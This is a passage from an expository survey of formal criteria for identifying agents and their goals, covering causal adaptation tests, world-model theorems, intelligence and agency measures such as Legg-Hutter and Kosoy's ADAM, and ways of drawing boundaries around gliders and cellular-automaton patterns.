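Someone also has to decide which variables are ordinary and which are mechanisms. In a comment on the work of Kenton and colleagues, the researcher Ryan Carey says that the criterion works well where this division is clear. It is often unclear in a program, where data and rules sit in the same memory. For example, a neural network's weights are a fixed rule while the network plays a game, but they are data that change at every step while it learns. Abel and colleagues make a related point about adaptation. A policy that gives different outputs for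 different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose someone replaces the heater that an ordinary thermostat controls with a cooler. The thermostat will still switch the machine on when the room is cold, making the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it isn't an agent. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known the machine would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

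For most systems trained by reinforcement learning, "Discovering Agents" likewise counts the training process as an agent but generally not the trained policy. The policy is frozen after training, so it won't respond to a change in what its actions do, but retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. By this standard, AlphaGo's policy network isn't an agent, although Orseau and colleagues think it strongly invites the intentional stance.

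An appendix to "Discovering Agents" shows how learning creates links between mechanisms. In its example, an algorithm chooses between the arms of a slot machine and receives a reward. Its policy in round 2 depends on its choice and reward in round 1. If the model leaves out the events of round 1 but keeps the mechanism behind that reward, this mechanism has a direct link to the policy in round 2. Kenton and colleagues then merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, so that an intervention changes both rounds and the observer measures the policy in the later one. This produces a terminal link from the reward to the choice. An environment program contains only a sequence of states, so links between mechanisms must come from ordinary histories like this one.

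Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. This explains thermostats convincingly. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that people who bring the usual sense of "agent" to the paper risk misunderstanding it.

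Considering the creation process is mostly unhelpful when searching for one person in a model. It isn't needed to recognize the person, because people change their behaviour when they learn that their actions have new effects, and language makes it easy to tell them. It also makes the search pick up hammers and doorbells, since their makers would have made them differently for a different world, even though the agent in each of these cases is mainly the maker.

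Including the creation process can also change what the person appears to want. Someone who loves sweets will go to a different shop if the usual one stops selling them. If the sweets lost their food value but tasted the same, the person would probably still want them, so the link from sweets to the person's choices is terminal. Now suppose the candidate also includes the evolution that shaped human taste. If sweetness had never gone with nourishment, people would presumably not have evolved to like it, so the link from sweets is no longer terminal and, under the test, the goal becomes nourishment or reproduction. Anyone who wants to serve the person rather than evolution should count only policy changes that come through what the person perceives and learns.

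A narrow boundary is also hard to draw, because it must include a way for the candidate to learn of a change in what its actions do. Some thermostats have a switch for heating and cooling. Such a thermostat adapts correctly and passes the test by itself if the switch counts as an input that indicates what the machine does, but fails if flipping the switch counts as part of rebuilding the thermostat. Similarly, a neural network can respond to a change without retraining if its input describes the change.

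### What a system must know in order to adapt

The mouse needs to know only whether p and q are each above or below one half to choose correctly on the ice. A system that adapts to more kinds of change needs to know more. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that is told what has changed and must respond well without retraining. They prove that anyone who knows the agent's policy for a large enough set of changes can work out a causal model of its environment.

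The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's best choice switches. Suppose an agent wants to carry an umbrella exactly when it rains. An experimenter tells it that a machine will force rain with probability r and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is c, the total chance is r + (1 − r)c, and the agent should start carrying the umbrella when this reaches one half. If it switches at r = 3/8, then c must be 1/5, because 3/8 + 5/8 × 1/5 = 1/2, so the experimenter can learn the natural chance of rain from the agent's choices alone. The experimenter can also use this method to find out what causes rain, since seeding the clouds would move the switching point but tampering with a barometer would not.

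Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all problems of their kind, knowing the optimal policies under every mixture of such changes is enough to work out the causal links and probabilities of everything that affects the utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model are roughly proportional to the shortfall, and the model may lack weak causal links. The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's choice doesn't change anything in the environment that affects its utility, so it doesn't cover the mouse, whose choice changes its position. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to tasks in which the choice does change such things. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, gives an example of such a task, in which a sprinkler controller's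 decisions change how damp a lawn is, and its utility depends on the dampness and the water it wastes.

A second line of work keeps the environment fixed and changes the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer an agent a choice at the start of a task. It will repeat an action many times, and must bet on whether a certain result will follow at most k times or more than k times. A good agent switches its bet as k passes the expected number, which reveals the probability P of the result. If the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to n steps, the error in the recovered probability is at most

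√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an action works 75% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of up to 101 steps reveals that probability to within about 0.065. With goals a hundred times as long, the error is about a tenth of that. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next step needs no such model, because a single policy can be optimal for it whatever the probabilities are.

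Adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer always change together. An agent can plan for any goal in that room without knowing which of them causes the other, but it needs that knowledge to adapt if someone breaks the thermometer. The criterion in "Discovering Agents" can therefore be very demanding if a system must adapt to every change, though the paper's algorithm needs only one change of policy to draw a link.

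These theorems originally covered only agents that never randomize and that see the whole state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions and shows that fewer goals are enough. An agent that randomizes its actions must still learn about its environment, although its policy yields a less accurate model.

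*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average. If one bet wins with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, an agent whose success rate is within 5% of the best possible can choose the wrong bet at most 5.6% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent could always choose wrongly and still be within 5%. So good average performance requires an agent to know about large differences but not small ones. When the agent can't see everything, its memory must also distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions. For example, a mouse that watches someone hide cheese and then acts in the dark must remember where the cheese is.

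Nayebi also shows a limit on what anyone can recover. The probability of slipping on the ice may be the same in both directions, but that doesn't determine whether a mouse that slipped going right would also have slipped going left on that occasion. The same patch of ice might determine both outcomes, or each direction might have its own patch. Both possibilities imply the same results for every experiment, so even a perfect agent's policy can't reveal which is true.

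All these results concern information in a policy. Richens and colleagues say their results don't show that the agent uses a model to plan, and the theorems don't locate a model in any part of the machine. The theorems also show how to recover a model when the goal is known. Someone with an environment program already has a model of the environment and is looking for the goal, which is the problem inverse reinforcement learning addresses.

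The method may be more useful for finding out what a candidate believes. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts consistently with its own model of the world, the same questions recover that model, even where it is wrong. An observer could use this on a person who is mistaken about the ice, but would first have to work out how to give that person a goal and which of their movements count as an answer.

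## Intelligence measures: how few policies would do as well?

A system can respond to every change in the effects of its actions and still be bad at achieving its goals, so another group of proposals measures success directly. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best known of these, a formula based on the essential features of experts' informal definitions of human intelligence. The formula scores an agent whose inputs, outputs and rewards are already known, so it needs several additions before it can score a process inside an environment program. Vanessa Kosoy has since proposed measures that need fewer additions.

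### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They give a policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

The sum runs over computable environments ν. K(ν) is the description length of ν, and V(π, ν) is the expected total reward that π earns in ν, which lies between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximizes this sum.

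Two environments each have two buttons with a light above each button, and one of the lights comes on at random at every step. The simpler environment takes 10 bits and rewards pressing the left button, while the other takes 12 bits and rewards pressing the button under the light. A policy that always presses left gets a reward of 1 in the simpler environment and 0.5 in the other, which adds 1/1,024 + 0.5/4,096, or 4.5/4,096, to its score. A policy that follows the light gets 0.5 and 1, which adds 3/4,096. The policy that ignores its input scores higher here, although other environments in the full sum would presumably favour the one that uses it.

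### Scoring a process inside a program

An observer has to give Dennett's chess player on the Life grid an interface before scoring it this way. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, an earlier essay, lists this as the first problem with the formula, which it calls inherently Cartesian.

To be scored by the formula, the chess player also needs a reward from the environment, which Orseau and Ring (2012) write as a function of the observation in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*. Nothing on the Life grid rewards the player for winning. An observer could declare one of its inputs to be the reward, but the player would ignore that input and might get a low score however well it played. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, a LessWrong essay, similarly argues that it would be a mistake to call a machine stupid for making few staples if it wants only paperclips.

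That essay suggests measuring how much an agent tends to achieve things that are useful for almost any goal, such as harnessing energy. A machine that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would both score well. But as the essay acknowledges, an agent that is impatient or wants to die as fast as possible would neglect such things. The measure would also miss the chess player, which doesn't gather energy.

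The last addition is a way to transplant the process into other worlds. The chess player only ever meets one world, but the formula depends on its performance in all the others, so an observer would have to cut the pattern out and connect it to each of them. A policy in the formal sense has an output for every possible history, but a Life pattern may break up if it receives gliders in the wrong places. Even with all these additions, the score wouldn't show what the player wants, because the observer chose the reward.

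### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The weights in the formula depend on the choice of reference machine. This choice has little effect on description length, because translating programs from one machine to another adds only a fixed number of bits. It can affect intelligence scores much more. If translation adds 10 bits, a policy that scores 0.5 on one machine could score as little as 0.5/1,024, or about 0.0005, on another.

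*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by Leike and Hutter, shows that changing the machine that defines the prior can bring AIXI's score as close as one likes to the bottom of the scale, and any computable policy's score as close as one likes to the top. The proof uses the prior that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy by punishing any departure from it. Suppose the policy is to press the same button every time, and the punishing world has about 99% of the weight. Any policy that departs can then expect less than 0.01 from that point on, so the button presser's score is close to the highest that any policy can reach. If AIXI has planned with an ordinary machine and its first action is different, its score is close to the lowest.

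Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions gives every policy the same score. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and lives for m steps. On the new machine, every program starts with m extra bits, and the machine reverses the agent's action at each step where the extra bit is 1. Since all settings of these bits have equal weight, the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions whatever the agent does, so the agent's actions make no difference to its expected reward. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program has more than m bits. That seems right, but they also say that the question of which machine to choose has no answer in sight.

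### Counting the policies that do as well

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, objects both to this dependence on the machine and to the fixed reward. Kosoy's alternative works with any utility function U and asks how hard it is to match the candidate. Draw a policy π′ at random from some baseline distribution over policies. Then

g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[π′ has at least as much expected utility as π]

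If one policy in 1,024 does as well as the candidate, g is 10 bits. For example, a maze might have ten forks and only one route to the exit. Flipping a coin at each fork finds that route with probability 1/1,024, so a candidate that takes it scores 10 bits. It would score 1 bit if half of all routes led out, and zero if every route did.

The score depends only on how U ranks the policies, so multiplying U by a positive number doesn't change it. Reversing U does, which is an advantage over MEG. In the corridor with cheese at one end, a mouse has four fixed rules available: always left, always right, towards the cheese and away from it. A mouse that goes towards the cheese scores 2 bits for wanting it, because only one rule in four does as well. A mouse that runs away scores zero for wanting the cheese and 2 bits for wanting to avoid it. As Armstrong and Mindermann would point out, this assumes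 the mouse is good at getting what it wants.

### Why a goal has to pay for its length

Any policy gets a high g under the imitation goal, which rewards a candidate for doing exactly what that candidate does. If a mouse makes 30 left-or-right turns in a maze, only one of the 2^30 possible routes does as well by this goal, so g is 30 bits, as it would be for any other route. *PreDCA*, an overview of Kosoy's protocol for aligning AI with its user's goals, gives the example of a table that is very good at being exactly the table it is.

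The remedy is to subtract the description length of the goal, which gives a net score of g(π | U) − K(U). The overview also uses these quantities to compare goals. The probability that the candidate has goal U is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[π′ does at least as well] = 2^(g(π | U) − K(U))

so each extra bit of net score doubles the odds.

Suppose the mouse's 30 turns lead to a piece of cheese that lies against the east wall. Of the 2^30 possible routes, 64 reach the cheese and 4,096 reach the wall somewhere. The goal lengths in this table are invented. The last length is 30 bits for the list of turns plus 5 bits for the condition that the route must match it.

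| Goal | Routes that do as well | g | K(U) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | 2^6 of 2^30 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Reach the east wall | 2^12 of 2^30 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Make exactly these 30 turns | 1 of 2^30 | 30 | 35 | −5 |

The contrived goal has the highest g, but it is behind the cheese by 17 bits, or about 131,000 to 1. The cheese is ahead of the wall by only 3 bits, or 8 to 1, so the wall would rank first in a programming language where "cheese" took four more bits to define.

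The weight given to K(U) relative to g also matters. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), which proposes using these formulas to find a person's values in a neural model, says that equal weights are probably not right. If each bit of K(U) subtracted two bits from the score, the cheese and the wall would tie at zero, and at three bits the wall would score higher. The paper suggests finding the best weight through experiments on simpler agents.

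With the one-for-one rate, an observer can search through every possible goal and a random policy will still rarely get a high net score. For any single goal, a policy drawn at random from the baseline has a chance of at most 2^(−n) of reaching a g of n bits. A net score of n requires a g of n + K(U), which has a chance of at most 2^(−n) · 2^(−K(U)). The weights 2^(−K(U)) add up to at most 1 over all goals, so the chance of a net score of n or more on at least one goal is at most 2^(−n). For 12 bits, that is at most 1 in 4,096. Searching through candidates needs a separate penalty, as it does in the Bayesian test.

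### Which policies belong in the baseline

The maze example treats all routes as equally likely, which gives simple behaviour too high a score. Suppose a mouse turns left 30 times. If "always turn left" takes 6 bits to describe, the goal of following that rule takes 11. The mouse's net score is 30 − 11 = 19 bits, which is higher than that of the mouse that found the cheese, and a broken thermostat would score just as well.

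Kosoy draws policies from a simplicity prior instead. The left-turning rule then has a probability of about 2^(−6), so its g falls to about 6 and its net score to −5. The mouse that found the cheese still scores about 12, as long as no program much shorter than 24 bits leads to the cheese. This baseline discounts behavior that a simple rule can explain, as the simple devices do in Orseau and colleagues' test, whereas MEG has no such discount.

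The baseline also determines how much clumsiness lowers a candidate's score. If the baseline contains only the four fixed rules in the corridor, a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 2 bits, the same as a perfect mouse, because only the perfect rule does as well as either mouse. Suppose the baseline also includes rules that randomize, with a separate chance of heading for the cheese at each end of the corridor, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Then 8% of policies do at least as well as the clumsy mouse, so it scores 3.6 bits. The chance of drawing a policy that matches the perfect mouse is zero, so the perfect mouse's g is infinite.

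### Charging for beliefs too

Expected utility also depends on what the candidate believes about its environment. A belief that any departure from the policy leads to disaster, like the prior that upset Legg and Hutter's ranking, makes the policy optimal for almost any goal. Kosoy's Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, therefore charges for the beliefs and the goal together. It models the beliefs as the Solomonoff prior on some reference machine M, and K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that specifies both U and M. One version of ADAM is the highest value, over every U and M, of

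−log₂ Pr[π′ does at least as well by U, given M] − K(U, M)

Another version, which Kosoy slightly prefers, is the highest value of

K(simplest policy that does at least as well by U, given M) − K(U, M)

A prior that penalizes every departure from π has to include a description of π, so the added complexity roughly cancels the gain. Kosoy's earlier formulation penalized beliefs by how far they diverge from a standard Solomonoff prior. Another variant averages over goals and machines instead of taking the best pair.

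The two formulas can give different answers. If the simplest successful policy takes 50 bits and a thousand others take 55 bits each, their total probability is close to 2^(−45). The first formula then starts from 45 bits and the second from 50. Kosoy leaves open whether the two formulas always agree up to a constant.

Kosoy reports that changing the machine on which K measures lengths changes the second version's score by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter's measure has no such bound. AIXI's score is infinite, because no computable policy does as well. A computable policy can't score much more than its own description length, so Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. A thermostat with four possible rules can therefore score only a few bits, and the constant from changing machines could easily be larger than its score.

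A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised the serious objection that some very capable optimizers may score low on this version. The problem comes from the interpreter that kept the odds within fixed limits in the Bayesian comparison of agents and devices. If the interpreter takes c bits plus the description of the goal U, and does at least as well as the candidate, the candidate's score for U can't exceed about c. The interpreter needs a limit on how long it searches, but a fast-growing function can specify an enormous limit in very few bits.

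AlphaGo's policy network, for example, can't score highly as an agent with the goal of winning, however well it plays. Kosoy accepts the objection and regards this version as a toy model. A more realistic version would also penalize computation, as the speed prior does. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, so the penalty for searching the game exhaustively could be several hundred bits, and the network could then score much higher.

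### Which environments count

An observer with an environment program could calculate expected utility in the world the candidate actually occupies, but *Finding Goals in the World Model* points out that the candidate may be about to die there. For a passenger on a plane that will crash whatever they do, every policy leads to the same result, so g is zero for the goal of survival. The observer could instead start the test at the beginning of the passenger's life, but the paper calls this odd, and it is hard to say when that life began.

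The alternative is to weight environments by simplicity, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. This puts most of the weight on very simple worlds that look nothing like the real one. A 20-bit world counts 2^980 times as much as a 1,000-bit world, and someone who copes well with city traffic may have no advantage in the 20-bit world. Many goals also have no meaning in such simple worlds. For example, an agent can't have the goal of reaching the cheese in a world that only prints one digit forever. It might be better to use modest changes to the actual program, such as moving the cheese or sending the passenger on a different flight, though someone would have to decide which changes are modest.

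ADAM avoids the problem of meaningless goals by defining U on the candidate's own inputs and outputs. But people care about things they never observe, such as the number of people who suffer from malaria, which is Kosoy's example. A utility function on inputs can reward someone for evidence that malaria has declined, but not for the decline itself. One could replace the true goal with its expected value given the inputs, but different agents have different inputs, and no natural prior covers them all. Kosoy concludes that one couldn't then say whether two agents want the same thing.

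### Is behaviour enough?

All these scores depend only on the policy, so, like the Bayesian test, they can't distinguish a table of chess replies from a player who thinks. Contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kosoy still hopes that behaviour can reveal goals, because a contrived goal has a net score of about zero, while a simple goal behind a complicated policy can score much higher.

Kosoy also conjectured that if a policy is AIXI for two utility functions, the two must be locally equivalent, meaning that near any given history, one is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. After a reader asked about changing the utility far from anything the policy does, Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated is false. If we set the utility of everything that follows an action the policy never takes to zero, the policy is still optimal, so its behaviour can't show which utility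 function is right. For example, if a mouse never enters the cellar, its behaviour doesn't show how much it dislikes the cellar. Kosoy thinks a weaker version of the conjecture may still be true.

Looking inside the system might help here. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* suggests that a mouse's brain may store something like a value for each state rather than a utility function. In its simplest example, an agent at a starting point can go left or right and then stays there forever. The values of left and right can be anything, but the value of the start must equal the higher of the two. If left is worth 3 and right is worth 5, the start is worth 5. These stored numbers show how much the agent prefers right, which its choice alone doesn't reveal. To infer such a system's goals, one would look for the values that can change freely without making the others inconsistent.

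Kosoy's answer is to count more things as behaviour. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks whether a person's inputs and outputs are light on the retina and muscle contractions, or electrical signals at the surface of the brain or the cortex, and whether they include inner speech. If they do, the policy includes some of what the person thinks, and g could distinguish two people who act alike for different reasons. But we have to choose the inputs and outputs before computing g, because each choice gives a different policy for the same person.

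## A glider in the Game of Life: drawing a boundary where none is marked

All the scores described so far require someone to choose the candidate's inputs and outputs first. Gliders in Conway's Game of Life are a good test of whether a definition can determine these instead, because people who watch Life agree on where the gliders are and its physics is a single rule. At each step, a cell becomes ON if it has three ON neighbours, stays unchanged if it has two, and becomes OFF otherwise.

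These grids follow a glider through one period, with # for an ON cell:

```
 start      tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the start, the leftmost cell of the second row has three ON neighbours, so it turns ON. The ON cell in the top row has only one, so it turns OFF. Only one cell, the third in the second row, is ON in both the first grid and the last, and it is OFF at tick 3. After eight ticks, none of the original five cells is ON. A candidate defined as a fixed set of cells therefore stops matching the glider almost immediately.

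### What a glider survives

In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer (2014) works out everything that can happen to a glider in one tick. He defines a glider as a three-by-three pattern that reappears after four ticks, one cell away diagonally. Of the 512 possible patterns, 16 qualify. They are rotations and mirror images of two shapes, the wedge (the first grid above) and the rocket (the second).

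The five ON cells turn into the next shape only if all the other cells next to them are OFF. Beer therefore counts those 17 OFF cells as part of the glider and treats them as its boundary, for 22 cells in all. The 24 cells surrounding these have 2^24 possible settings, about 16.8 million, and Beer tried every one on both shapes. A glider is still there at the next tick, though perhaps facing another way, in 72,440 settings (0.43%) for the wedge and 22,496 (0.13%) for the rocket.

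The settings that a glider survives fall into six classes, depending on which glider results. Four classes apply to the wedge and two to the rocket. For each shape, one class has the same effect as empty surroundings, while the others change the glider's shape, orientation or direction. Because all settings in a class have the same effect, it is impossible to tell from the resulting glider which of them it met.

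A glider that survives one tick may not survive the next. Beer also left the rest of the grid empty and let the surrounding cells follow the rule. Of the wedge's 72,440 survivable encounters, only 4,458 still left a glider after two ticks, and 2,241 after more than ten.

In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) later derived the glider's limits from the way its cell updates depend on one another, without trying every setting. They also counted the possible arrangements of a larger region of 78 cells with a glider at the centre. The glider lasts another tick in about 1 in 786 of them.

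This analysis gives the glider an interface, with the classes of surroundings as inputs and the changes in its shape and direction as outputs. The Bayesian comparison of agents and devices would then be easy, because six short rules predict everything a glider does until something destroys it, so adding a goal would explain nothing more. But Beer began with a pattern people had already identified, and his analysis doesn't provide a general way to find others.

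### Patterns in space and time

Biehl explains in *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* why we can't model a glider by permanently splitting the grid into two interacting machines, one for the glider and one for everything else. The split would have to appear and disappear with the glider. Also, a grid can contain one glider in the top left and another with the position and shape the first will have in 17 ticks. A glider's shape repeats every four ticks, so if the first is a wedge, the second is a rocket. A function that read the state of "this glider" from the grid would have to return both shapes at once.

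In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) therefore looks for candidate agents among patterns in space and time. Such a pattern specifies the states of particular cells at particular ticks. It can include different cells at different ticks, and it can occur in one run of the world but not in another. A glider's whole history is one such pattern.

Most such patterns are arbitrary collections of cells. Biehl keeps only those in which every part makes the other parts more probable. To check this, we divide the pattern into parts and calculate

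log₂ [ P(whole pattern) / ( P(part 1) · P(part 2) · … ) ]

The result is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would by chance. We repeat this for every possible division and take the lowest result. If that is positive, the pattern is integrated, and Biehl counts it as an entity.

One of Biehl's examples is a world of two cells, A and B, that keep their starting states forever. Suppose each independently starts ON with probability 1/2. The pattern "A is ON at ticks 1 and 2" has probability 1/2, and so does each of its two parts, which gives log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit. The pattern "A and B are ON at ticks 1 and 2" has probability 1/4. Dividing it by tick gives log₂(1/4 ÷ 1/16) = 2 bits, but dividing it by cell gives log₂(1/4 ÷ 1/4) = 0. So by this measure, a single cell's history counts as an entity but the pair's does not, as one would hope. The pattern "A is ON at ticks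 1 and 3", which skips a tick, also counts as a separate entity.

The measure requires probabilities, which is a serious difficulty for environment programs. In a deterministic program with a fixed starting grid, everything that happens has probability 1, so every pattern that occurs scores log₂ 1 = 0 and none counts as integrated. An observer therefore has to choose a distribution over starting grids, and that choice can change which patterns count.

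The calculation is also too large for a glider, whose 22 cells at a single tick can be divided into parts in about 4.5 × 10^15 ways. Biehl computed the integrated patterns only for worlds of two cells and three ticks, and leaves open whether gliders in Life are integrated patterns. Even if they are, that would not be enough to make them agents, because a soap bubble would also pass the test. A search for agents would also have to test for goals, for example by scoring how well each pattern serves some utility function.

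Biehl and Virgo (2026), in *Towards chemistries in dynamical systems*, follow gliders through time without measuring integration. They list the gliders present at one tick and at the next, and match each one to any glider within the distance an influence can travel in one tick. They argue that two different gliders can never both be within that distance of the same glider, so each has at most one match. Single ON cells can have several matches, because a cell that turns ON always has three ON neighbours, and any of them could have "moved" there. Biehl and Virgo speculate that this is why people describe gliders, but not ON cells, as moving objects. The observer still has to supply the list of shapes to follow.

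### Acting under fixed laws

If fixed laws determine everything, it is unclear how a pattern could do anything. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, answer this by comparing possible runs of the same world. Given a list of entities, they say that an entity acts at tick t if another entity could have occupied the same cells at that tick, with everything outside those cells unchanged, and would have been different at tick t + 1. The cells outside the entity at tick t therefore don't determine which of the two futures follows.

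A glider can act in this sense, as Biehl notes, and the first grid above provides an example. Swapping the states of the glider's middle cell and the cell below it gives a different glider:

```
. # .          . # .
. . #          . # #
# # #          # . #
moves down     moves up
and right      and right
```

Both gliders, with their boundaries, occupy the same 22 cells, and the rest of the grid can be the same for both. The first glider therefore counts as acting when it moves down and right.

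This is a very weak sense of acting. In the two-cell world, a cell that stays ON acts at every tick, because it could have been OFF while the other cell stayed the same. Completely random events would also count as actions. Biehl and Polani leave their exclusion to the choice of entities or to a later definition of goals.

For perception, they fix an entity's history up to tick t and consider the surroundings it could have at that tick. Two surroundings count as the same perception if the entity's possible next steps have the same probabilities in both. Biehl is confident that this generalizes Beer's classes, though he gives no proof.

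The perceptions are unique only if two different entities with the same past can never occur in the same run. Integrated patterns break this condition. For example, "A is ON at ticks 1 and 2" and "A is ON at ticks 1, 2 and 3" have the same past until the third tick, and both occur in any run where A is ON at all three ticks. With a better list of entities, these definitions would supply the interface that all the earlier tests assume.

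### Markov blankets

Another way to draw a boundary is to look for variables that screen off an inside from an outside. A set of variables is a Markov blanket between the two if

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) · P(outside | blanket)

Given the state of the blanket, learning about the outside doesn't change the probabilities for the inside. Suppose the weather is cold half the time, a sensor reports it correctly 90% of the time, and a heater follows the sensor's report 90% of the time. In cold weather, the heater is on with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and in warm weather with probability 0.18. But when the sensor reports cold, the heater is on with probability 0.9 whatever the weather. The sensor is therefore a blanket between the heater and the weather.

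In 2013 the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that a blanket of this kind characterizes living things. The blanket has sensory states, which affect the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the world. Friston illustrated this with a simulation of 128 particles, in which the inside is always the eight most closely connected particles. Biehl objects that the number eight is arbitrary and that the method finds exactly one entity at every moment. The method also doesn't specify what makes the entity at one moment the same as the entity at the next. If one cluster loosens while another tightens, the supposed organism can jump from the first to the second.

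A more basic problem is that blankets are everywhere. Even a single Life cell at one tick has one, including a cell in the middle of an empty grid. The blanket consists of 42 other cells: the nine that determine the cell from the previous tick, the nine it affects at the next tick, and the 24 others that also affect those next-tick cells.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a related objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They argue that finding a blanket in a statistical model doesn't establish a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings without further assumptions. Adding a variable to the model can move the blanket even though the organism stays the same. The objection is somewhat weaker for an environment program, because the program supplies the variables. But someone still has to choose a distribution over starting grids and decide which of the many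 blankets matter.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, allow the blanket to move. Their algorithm labels each small element of a system as inside, blanket or outside at each moment, and searches for labels that let a few large-scale variables summarize what happens. An element can't go directly from inside to outside, and the probability that it changes label depends only on the large-scale variables of the blanket.

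A glider obeys the rule about labels if its five ON cells are the inside and the 17 OFF cells around them are the blanket. Every cell in the glider's path joins the blanket before it turns ON, and every cell that turns OFF belongs to the blanket at the next tick. Moving blankets therefore suit gliders much better than fixed ones. Finding even a fixed blanket exactly is computationally hard, so Beck and Ramstead look for a compressed summary of the system instead. Their method finds objects, including ones that aren't agents, such as a stone rolling downhill.

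### Patches of grid that count as policies

In Life, an influence can travel at most one cell per tick, so we can predict the next state of a finite set of cells from those cells and the ones touching them. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) calls such a set, together with its boundary and its update rule, a boundaried process. The boundary of a single cell contains 8 cells when we predict one tick ahead and 24 when we predict two.

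They describe an embedded agent as an automaton made of input, output and internal cells. One rule updates the internal cells from the inputs and the current internal state, and another sets the outputs. They prove that the automaton counts as a policy facing an environment if, for some k, the input cells are exactly the boundary of the internal cells for k ticks. The environment is then a partially observable Markov decision process, the model Biehl and Virgo used to interpret a machine's internal states, and the automaton acts on it as a policy with memory.

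The condition rules out hidden channels. If a stream of gliders could reach the internal cells without passing through the input cells, the automaton's behaviour would depend on something other than its inputs and memory, so no policy of this kind could describe it.

The condition is weak in other respects. The boundary of a ten-by-ten patch, for one tick, is the ring of 44 cells around it. If we choose this ring as the input, the patch meets the condition whatever it contains. Dennett's chess machine could meet it, and so could an empty patch of the same size. An observer can use the theorem to check whether a chosen part of the world has a proper interface, but not to decide which part to choose. The theorem also assumes fixed cells, so a glider that crosses the patch is part of the automaton's internal state for about 40 ticks and then part of its environment.

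### Flipping cells in 2,000 small worlds

An observer could also look for a boundary by changing one cell at a time and tracking the effects. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, did this with one-dimensional cellular automata. Each automaton is a ring of 210 cells, and each cell updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Ten adjacent cells form the candidate and follow a different rule from the other 200.

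LuValle and colleagues sampled 2,000 pairs of rules. They let each world run for 64 ticks, flipped one cell, and compared the next 32 ticks with the same run without the flip. From many such runs they calculated how much a change inside the candidate affects the outside (X), how much a change outside affects the inside (Y), and how much of a change persists inside when they hold the outside to its original course (S). They call S(X + Y) the coupling.

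The coupling was positive in 1,625 pairs and zero in 375. The surroundings affected the candidate more than it affected them in 900 pairs, and the reverse was true in 725. Even simple rules with no task to perform can produce coupling, so it isn't a sign of agency.

The experiment can't locate a candidate, because LuValle and colleagues set the boundary themselves, as they acknowledge. Its position matters. For one pair of rules, influence was mainly inward when the candidate was six cells wide and mainly outward when it was twenty cells wide. (Widening the candidate also changed which rule some cells followed, so the difference isn't due only to the observer's choice.)

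Even the right boundary would not reveal a goal. LuValle and colleagues compare two controllers that respond to a noisy signal. One aims for the correct response and the other for the opposite. Both get the same score on all the information measures, but the first succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%. MEG has the same weakness because it always gives a goal and its opposite the same score.

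### Reading a chess game into a rock

To show that Dennett's chess machine plays chess, an observer needs both a boundary around it and a decoder, a rule that specifies which streams of gliders stand for which moves. If any decoder is allowed, an observer could find chess players everywhere.

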